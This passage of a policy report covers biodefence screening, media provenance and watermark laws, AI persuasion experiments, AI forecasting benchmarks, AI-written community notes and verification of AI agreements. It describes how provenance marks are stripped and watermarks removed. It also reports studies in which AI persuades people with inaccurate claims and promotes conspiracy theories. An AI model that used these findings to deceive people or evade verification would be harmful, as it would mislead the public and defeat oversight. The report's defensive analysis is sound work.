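Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American screening rules could spread to suppliers in other countries through trade, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to follow them. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and wants the United States to raise screening in its AI talks with China. The United States probably needs both approaches, because trade pressure may work on large exporters but can't influence suppliers that never sell to Americans.

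### Are defenders using AI yet?

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 to give approved organisations sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. OpenAI has also offered the model to selected government agencies and allied partners. The first organisations mostly described what they hoped to do. Fourth Eon Biosecurity planned to test the model in software that screens DNA by its function and might catch dangerous designs that don't resemble known sequences. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining whether AI could help it choose better drug and vaccine candidates. CEPI, an international coalition that supports epidemic vaccines, got access while working on several threats, including an Ebola outbreak.

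These are sensible uses, and OpenAI has since widened access, as it announced in October in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. But access alone doesn't show that anyone has produced a defence sooner. Better evidence would be a screening tool that catches designs other tools miss, or a vaccine candidate that reaches a trial months earlier than it would have without AI.

SecureBio's software flags a small fraction of fragments for human review, but sequencing had grown so much that reviewers were struggling to keep up. SecureBio now gives the flagged fragments to frontier models, along with a search tool for known sequences and written criteria for judging each fragment. It reports that the models handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80 per cent. Planners would also want to know how often the models dismiss something important. Even with perfect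 models, samples would still have to travel to a laboratory, and SecureBio is exploring how to automate parts of the work there.

### Which defence should come first?

Governments can work on screening, detection and protective supplies at the same time, because each depends mainly on different people. Lawmakers and regulators have to extend screening, purchasing officials buy masks, and laboratories run detection tests. But all three need the same limited money and political attention, so it still matters which governments do first.

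Screening DNA orders should probably come first. The software exists, many large suppliers already use it, and it can stop some attacks before anyone is infected. Legal work will take most of the remaining time, and AI won't shorten it much. Screening is most useful against individuals and small groups. It doesn't stop a state that can make its own DNA or someone who already has a sample of a pathogen, and it doesn't help with natural outbreaks.

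Countries also need to order protective supplies in advance to benefit much from better detection. In the earlier example, the more sensitive network gave officials 26 days before a tenth of the population was infected. That may be enough time to hand out stored respirators, but it is too short to build a factory for them or develop a vaccine. Masks and cleaner air also work against many airborne pathogens, so nobody has to predict which one an attacker will choose.

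One could argue for putting detection ahead of supplies, since officials need to know when to release the supplies. If a disease quickly makes people very ill, hospitals would provide some warning even without metagenomics. But if a pathogen spreads for months before causing symptoms, hospitals would notice too late, and detection would be far more valuable. This is a good reason to keep existing surveillance sites open and expand metagenomic testing while the supplies are on order, rather than closing sites now to save money and rebuilding them after a warning.

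### Why access to AI matters too

Even with all these defences, biology may favour attackers, because a contagious pathogen copies itself while a government has to get protection to each person. Pilz and colleagues warned that defenders may not find a cure even if their AI model is better than the attacker's. ChinaTalk adds that screening could work 99.9 per cent of the time and still fail if one competent attacker finds the gap.

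Physical work slows attackers as well as defenders. In Hong and colleagues' trial, about 94 per cent of participants failed to complete the core tasks, with or without AI, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory. This is somewhat reassuring, but the difficulty of laboratory work is weak protection against a trained team, and future models may be better at guiding beginners.

The case for restricting access is therefore stronger for the most capable biological models than for many other uses of AI. OpenAI aims to do this with GPT-Rosalind by giving vetted researchers access that the public doesn't get. Public health laboratories, like cyber defenders, should seek approval for access before an emergency.

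Restrictions may also stop working before the other defences are ready. The new American screening policy takes full effect 11 months after its release. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to AISI, and the gap in biology could be longer or shorter. If it is similar, a dangerous capability that appeared in a closed model in November 2026 could be free to download by the following summer, before the screening rules are fully in force even for federally funded laboratories. Developers of open-weight models would then need to test for that capability before each release and withhold the weights if they found it.

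## Has media provenance arrived in time for convincing fakes and AI persuasion?

Media provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from and how people altered it, came too late for the first convincing fakes. By 2022 people could no longer tell AI-generated faces from photographs, but the main laws requiring AI companies to mark their output took effect only in August 2026. Social media platforms still miss much of that output. Provenance can still help someone check a suspicious video, but it does little against AI systems that persuade with arguments, because people can change their minds even when they know they are talking to a machine.

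### Three ways to check where an image came from

The main system for *signed records* comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls its records Content Credentials. The system works in five steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of what it did, such as "created using generative AI".
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the image.
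3. It signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key.
4. If someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed entry.
5. The viewer's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signatures. They won't match if someone has changed the image in any other way.

These records are easy to lose. A journalist found that the download button for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the record, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. Free websites will also delete the record, as the LessWrong post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* points out. Even an intact signature shows only which device or program signed the file, not whether the scene was real, so a camera will sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

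*Invisible watermarks*, such as Google's SynthID, are part of the image or sound itself. The generator makes many tiny changes in a pattern that people don't notice but a matching tool can check for. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* recommends using both watermarks and signed records where possible, because watermarks may survive changes that remove a signed record but generally carry less information. When NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, removed the visible watermarks from five images made with Google's generator, Google's Gemini chatbot still recognised all five as AI-generated, probably because the invisible watermarks were still there.

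However, a watermark identifies only the output of companies that add one. Someone running an open-weight image generator can delete the step that adds the watermark. Heavy editing may also destroy a watermark, and a forger might try to discredit a genuine photograph by copying a watermark onto it.

*Detectors* look for signs of AI in files that have no mark, so they can work even if the forger doesn't cooperate. Developers train them on large collections of real and fake media. But the signs change with each new generator, and platforms can blur them by compressing the file. General chatbots are a poor substitute. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT failed to spot 92 per cent of the Sora videos in a NewsGuard test, and that another chatbot, Grok, attributed one to a non-existent programme called "Sora News".

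When fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag more genuine videos than fakes. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine videos. It flags 95 fakes and 198 genuine videos, so about two thirds of the flagged videos are genuine.

### Why everyone has to adopt provenance together

A photograph's signed provenance record helps a viewer only if the camera creates it, the editing software preserves it, the platform keeps and displays it, and the viewer understands it. This dependence weakens each company's reason to go first, since a camera maker gains few customers by adding a record that Instagram removes.

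Partial adoption also makes it hard to tell genuine pictures that have no record from fakes. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 genuine pictures and 100 fakes, and none of the fakes has a valid camera signature. If cameras sign 10 per cent of the genuine pictures, 900 genuine pictures and 100 fakes lack a valid signature. A picture without one then has a 10 per cent chance of being fake, compared with 9 per cent for any picture before the newsroom checked signatures, so a missing signature is almost no evidence that a picture is fake.

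If cameras sign 95 per cent of the genuine pictures, only 50 unsigned ones are genuine, and an unsigned picture has a 67 per cent chance of being fake. Signatures are now very useful to the newsroom, but the people who took those 50 pictures will find it harder to prove that their pictures are real. Some may have old phones, and others may have removed the record because it could identify them to a government they were filming.

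Labels can also directly cast doubt on genuine pictures. Root.cz's Czech article *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* describes someone who photographs a concert and finds an "AI info" label on the picture the next morning. Modern phones combine several exposures and reduce noise, often with software that a platform may count as AI. The more often genuine pictures get this label, the easier it is for a politician caught on camera to claim that the video is fake.

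### When fakes became convincing and when marks appeared

Still images of faces became convincing first. In 2022 the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid reported that people trying to tell AI-generated faces from real ones were right 48 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another group that received training and feedback was right only 59 per cent of the time.

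Convincing fake voices followed within about three years. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid, people thought an AI copy of a voice belonged to the same person as the real recording about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised AI voices as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. It is harder to say when fake video became convincing. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies in 2024 and found that people's average accuracy for video was 57 per cent, which was not clearly better than chance. Those studies used older fakes, and today's are probably harder to spot.

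Provenance started later and spread slowly. Leica began selling the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in October 2023. OpenAI began adding them to images in 2024, according to its *Advancing content provenance*, and Meta began labelling AI media more widely in May 2024, according to its *Labeling AI Content*. C2PA now lists hundreds of members, including Sony, Nikon, Google and Meta, but nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many cameras in use can sign a picture. Most of the cameras in use are in phones that people bought before signing was common.

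Better figures exist for platforms because outsiders have tested them. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

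By May 2026 Indicator had repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Every platform had improved except Instagram, which labelled 15 of 105 images. Meta wasn't adding Content Credentials to the output of its meta.ai generator, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

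To test whether platforms preserve provenance records, Washington Post reporters posted a Sora video with valid Content Credentials to eight platforms. None kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was AI-generated, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that some platforms read the records but use them only internally.

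These tests were also easy, because the fakes came from large companies, most of which say they mark their output. If half the realistic fakes on a platform came from generators that add no mark, labelling 67 per cent of the marked ones would cover only about a third of the total. Labelling them at Instagram's rate would cover 7 per cent.

Instagram has since tightened its rules on AI content, putting more responsibility on creators. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that Meta won't recommend a realistic AI post to people who don't already follow the account unless the creator labels it, and that repeat offenders may face limits on their whole account. Engadget's *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* adds that Instagram will put a "captured with a camera" label on posts from its own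 camera, and later on some from other camera apps. That could help honest photographers, although Meta admits that its technology makes mistakes and misses some AI content. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that X is testing automatic tags too.

### What the law now requires

The European Union and California have the most important timetables for the companies in these tests.

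| Date | Place | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | AI companies must mark AI-generated media, and users of their systems must label deepfakes |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Large AI companies must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool |
| 30 September 2026 | California | The same duties extend to smaller AI companies |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Extra time ends for AI systems already on the market before August |
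| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms must let users inspect provenance records |
| 1 January 2028 | California | New cameras and phones must add provenance records by default |

The European duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but kept the August date for Article 50, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Older systems got four extra months, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Companies that used this extension should have recorded why they qualified, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026).

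In June the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for marking and labelling. Companies that sign it can use it to show any national authority that they comply. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

California changed its AI transparency law within weeks of it taking effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the new version covers any company whose generator is publicly accessible in the state, while the old one covered only those with more than a million monthly users. The law requires hidden marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but few existing methods are likely to meet that standard against a determined forger. Lawmakers seem to have known this,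 since TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* quotes the bill's finding that "AI provenance technology is still developing".

The new version also drops a rule that companies must offer users a visible label. This makes the platforms more important, because most people will never upload a video to a checking tool. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, a press release from the law's sponsor carried by EIN Presswire, presented the law as a help to voters in 2026. But the part that would help most of them, requiring platforms to let users inspect the records, doesn't take effect until January 2027, two months after the midterm elections.

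Neither law will do much about people who intend to break it. If a Californian AI company knows that a licensee has modified its generator so that it no longer complies, the company has 72 hours to withdraw the licence or send a warning. But it doesn't have to look for such cases, and it can't recall copies of an open-weight model from people's computers.

### What late provenance can still do

If "ready" means in wide use, media provenance was about four years late for convincing fake faces. It was also late for voices, and almost certainly for video. Late provenance is still worth having because fakes, like fraudulent emails, do harm every month.

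Media provenance is most useful to people who want to prove that their own material is genuine. A news agency or an election office can sign everything it publishes, and a journalist who receives a strange clip attributed to it can check for the signature. This works even if few others sign their material, because the journalist knows that this organization always does. Labels can also reduce casual deception by people who use ordinary AI tools and don't bother to remove them.

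Provenance is much less useful against a criminal who phones a victim using an AI imitation of a relative's voice. The victim has no file to inspect and little time to think. Hanging up and calling the relative back on a known number is a better defence and needs no new technology.

Better display of provenance records would help soonest, because a handful of companies control the main platforms and many of them already read the records. Brendan Quinn, who runs a standards body for the news industry, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow". Getting cameras to sign pictures will take much longer. Even if every phone sold from January 2028 does so and people replace their phones every four years, only half the phones in use will sign pictures by 2030.

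### Why labels don't stop persuasion

A perfect provenance system would still leave people exposed to persuasive AI. A chatbot can argue for a policy without faking anything, and its arguments can persuade people even when a label correctly identifies it as AI.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They conducted four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the effect of persuasion by comparing participants' ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

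| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

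The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it can supply. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. With those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

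The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers who agreed to a long text conversation with a stranger, which a political campaign can't easily arrange.

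Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, so these results don't show how a label would affect persuasion. Other experiments have tested labels. In one from 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by almost ten points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were.

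In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and that the change lasted at least two months. A later experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues found a similar effect whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. A label that made everyone ignore chatbots would therefore also have prevented AI persuasion that moved people towards the truth.

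A label may still be worth having, because people have a reasonable interest in knowing what they are talking to. But to reduce persuasion, defenders need to act on what makes it work. Developers could train models to make fewer false claims, and other AI tools could help people check what models say. The result for the slower AI suggests that limits on message length and speed might also help, at least on services whose owners want to apply them. A campaign that runs its own open-weight model could ignore these limits, but it would still need to reach people. Platforms can make that harder by checking that accounts belong to real people and restricting how many strangers each account can contact. The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off, so a campaign would probably have to reach the same people repeatedly.

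## Should tools for forecasting and judgement come before other defences?

A government that misjudges which threats matter or when they will arrive may build the wrong defence or start too late. Tools that improve forecasts and check facts could reduce both mistakes, which is a reason to build them first. Several AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as skilled people. But this is weak evidence that they can predict unprecedented events, such as the arrival of a new dangerous capability, and most deadlines for defences depend on when such events happen.

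### The case for putting them first

Forethought divides the handling of a new danger into identifying the problem, agreeing on a response and carrying it out. Better judgement in the first step can improve the other two. Forethought imagines software that passes each new piece of information through a database and highlights plans that need rethinking. For example, if AISI found that AI's hacking ability was growing faster than expected, the software could show officials which defences to start earlier.

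A judgement tool must be ready in time for the decision it should inform, which can come years before an attack. If a water company has to order new controllers in March, a forecast that arrives in April is too late, even if no attacker appears until 2030.

However, the benefits of a forecasting tool are spread thinly across many teams and depend on those teams following its advice. In the earlier example, one team could finish three defences on time for a total of 200 units. If it spends the first six months building a forecasting tool instead, it misses the earliest deadline and its total falls to 160. The tool is still worth building if it helps twenty other teams gain 5 units each, because those 100 units exceed the 40 lost. But if only a quarter of those teams follow its advice, they gain just 25 units, and the team should have built the missed defence instead.

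Urgent defences also can't wait for better advice. In the earlier hospital example, waiting six months for a forecasting tool would double the expected time without protection, even if the tool then gave the exact date of the threat. The hospitals would do better by starting now and using the tool in month 6 to decide whether to continue. If it shows that the threat is still years away, they can pause and save money.

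### How well AI systems forecast

An AI forecaster is usually a general model with extra software that guides its research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking a forecaster made by the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had split the work among three AI agents and read 16 websites, and after five it put the chance at 7 per cent. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

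The forecasting website Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI "bots". In spring 2026 each team had ten members, and both answered the same 99 questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table combines figures from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

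| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. At −1.25 the difference is about 1 per cent, which chance could easily explain. But nine of the ten professionals, scored individually, beat every bot.

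On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the contest covered only four months.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate benchmark, ForecastBench, with questions about data series, such as share prices, and about events that people bet on in prediction markets. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how well they would do on newer questions.

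Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. It also points out that one older model's answers almost exactly tracked the market prices it was shown, with a correlation of 0.994. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August no forecaster on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten those prices, so this doesn't show that people are better. But an AI that does well by copying a market may do worse on the many questions that no market covers.

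### What the scores leave out

Most forecasting tests cover weeks or months because researchers don't want to wait years for results. Testing a model on past events is faster, but its training data may include the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research and other studies, gives this as a reason to doubt several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters. It also cites evidence that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work.

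Planners also need to know what would happen if they acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead planners about the effect of acting. For example, hospitals that buy more security might suffer more attacks only because the hospitals most at risk buy the most security. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game they can replay with a single choice changed, to test whether AI can tell causation from correlation.

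Events without precedent are even harder to forecast. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and then adjust a little. Metaculus advises its own bots to put "extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for petrol prices, but it may lead forecasters to expect new AI capabilities later than they arrive. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, an AI forecaster asked to assume faster progress just raises its estimates on every AI question without really working out the consequences.

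Human specialists are not an obvious substitute for forecasting tools. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions.

AI forecasters are probably more useful for estimating how long a defence will take to prepare than for predicting when the threat will arrive. Preparation depends on short-term questions with many precedents, such as whether a factory will deliver on schedule or a legislature will pass a bill by June. A planner who learns that a delivery will probably be four months late can order earlier, even if nobody knows when the threat will arrive.

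### Checking facts and writing notes

During an outbreak or a cyber attack, people also need to know which reports are true. On the social network X, users can propose a "community note" that corrects or explains a post. Other users rate the note, and X shows it widely only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but only people can rate them.

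Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, and raters on the left and right also preferred them on average. But only 13 per cent of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. This was partly because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. The AI also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where platforms' own labels often fail.

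AI now writes notes on a much larger scale. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that one AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes X displayed in June 2026. The number of notes displayed each day has grown by 86 per cent since AI writers joined. Speed is still a problem, since half the posts in even the broadest feed for AI writers were more than three hours old when they entered it. Miller and colleagues work for X's owner, SpaceXAI, which also runs that AI writer, so outsiders should check the figures where they can. A "helpful" rating shows that a range of people accept a note, but doesn't prove that the note is true.

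### Can AI correct false beliefs?

A correct note achieves little if readers don't believe it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, participants described a theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it. Their confidence fell by 10.9 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second. It fell by 1.4 points in a control group that chatted with the AI about something else.

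Most of the effect came from facts. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, participants' confidence in their theory fell by only 3.8 points. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. A single tailored message had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation, so a health agency might be able to answer people's doubts in writing without running a chatbot. Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Even in the second experiment, only 23 per cent of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it.

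### How the tools can mislead

The same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told an AI to argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure of. In the first experiment, arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, but the difference in size was not significant. Participants' trust in AI rose more when it had misled them than when it had corrected them.

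The researchers also found that telling the AI to use only accurate information cut its power to promote conspiracies by about two thirds, but left it roughly as good at debunking them. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the conspiracy fell below its original level. These remedies work only if whoever runs the tool wants to use them. An official who relies on one company's chatbot can't easily tell whether the company has changed its instructions.

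*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed the division of labour that X now uses for community notes, in which both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. This makes it harder for X's owner, SpaceXAI, to impose its views through its own AI writer. The code for that writer is public, and the writer has to meet the same standards as its competitors, although SpaceXAI sets those standards.

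Forecasting companies can have conflicts of interest too. FutureSearch bets on a prediction market, and a founder of its competitor Preseen turned $35 into about $1.9 million on the same market in seven months. A government that buys forecasts could require the seller to disclose its bets on related events.

Several tools may also make the same mistake. The ten best-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. If three tools each miss a threat one time in five, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time if they are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they share a model and all its errors. *AI forecasting in 2026* recommends combining models from different companies, and cites several studies in which combined forecasts did better. But in Metaculus's spring tournament, accuracy began to fall once a team had more than about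 ten bots.

People may also stop thinking for themselves. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42 per cent had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw no need to write their own. It could also mean that fewer people are checking claims independently, and the figures don't show which explanation is right. In one experiment cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, an AI assistant made human forecasters 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. But if everyone on a panel consults the same assistant, the panel can't provide an independent check on it. An agency can preserve some independence with little effort by asking staff to record their own estimates before they see the AI's.

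### Who would have to use them, and by when?

The people who most need these tools are those who decide when other defences start.

| User | Decision | When the tool must be in use |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators' staff | Whether every DNA supplier must screen its orders | Early 2027, if Congress follows the Nuclear Threat Initiative's timetable |
| Health agencies | Which wastewater sites to keep | Before the next budget |
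| Water companies | Which controllers to replace | Before they place orders for the next shutdown |
| AI developers | Whether to publish a model's weights | Before each release |
| Social media platforms | How to handle false reports in an emergency | Before the emergency |

Some of these dates are only months away, and officials are not the quickest to adopt forecasting tools. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes Preseen's other founder as saying that hedge funds buy quickest, because they can act fast when they see a profit. Another forecasting company, Mantic, has worked for the British government. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a writer who works with Preseen, suggests that producing accurate forecasts may now be easier than working out how to use them.

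A funder would probably gain little by paying for another general forecasting bot, since investors and hobbyists already build them. Money might achieve more by helping agencies learn to use existing tools, or by paying for better tests on long-term and conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, and Good Judgment wants an open contest on questions that decision-makers choose. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that a few hundred people should work on such tools for now, because nobody yet knows which projects will be most useful and some could do harm.

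## When must tools for verifying AI agreements be ready?

Tools for checking that countries or companies keep an agreement about AI, called *agreement verification*, have to be ready when the parties become willing to sign one. Nobody knows when that will be. Governments might become willing suddenly, after a serious incident, and lose interest within months. If they can't check on each other during that time, they may sign a weaker agreement or none at all.

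### Why willingness sets the deadline

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that threats on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis can make even rivals cooperate fairly quickly. But rivals can end up with a narrower agreement when they can't settle how to verify compliance. In August 1963, ten months after the crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections to tell those tests from earthquakes. A treaty banning all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996.

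Better tools can also make governments more willing to agree. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a Cold War example in which new ways to verify missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that governments become willing to sign an AI agreement, and they stay willing for only a few months. A tool that takes two years to build has a 36 per cent chance of missing the first opportunity if work starts now, and a 49 per cent chance if work starts next year. If work starts only after governments become willing, the tool will miss it.

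*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) makes a similar case for building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. They argue that even people who doubt this should want governments to be able to halt development if they ever choose to.

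### Four things to check

Suppose two countries agree not to release any model above a certain size until it has passed safety tests. Using the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, each country would have to check four things about the other:

- It trained and ran its declared models in the way it described.
- Those models passed the tests.
- Its known data centres did no large undeclared work.
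- It has no hidden data centres.

A country that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so a nearly perfect method for one check adds little if another check is missing. The table compares the main methods using estimates from Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from MIRI's technical governance team.

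| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Time before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and inspections | How many chips a site has, and whether they stay there | What the chips compute | Inspections could start immediately |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Secrets kept by a small, loyal group | Little preparation |
| Power sensors and network taps | Whether activity fits the declared work | Violations within the margin of error | Months to two years for a first device, longer for wide use |
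| Rerunning samples of declared work | Whether the work gives the claimed result | Work that nobody declared | Probably years, since both sides must trust the computers |
| New features inside chips | What each chip ran | Older chips, and chips with security flaws | Several years |

### Finding the chips

A chip register records who owns each AI chip and where it is. New advanced AI chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

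Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million untraced.

Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. One with 1,000 chips looks much more like an ordinary building, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip limit for detection comes from a single open analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

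AI can search satellite images and electricity records much faster than people can, but false alarms limit how much this helps. If a program examines a million commercial buildings and wrongly flags one in a thousand, inspectors have 1,000 false alarms to check.

Governments should probably start the register first, before any agreement exists. Each year without one adds chips that somebody will later have to find. Hidden chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every year, then three years from now a hidden site with 10,000 chips could do what takes 80,000 chips today.

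### Checking what the chips are doing

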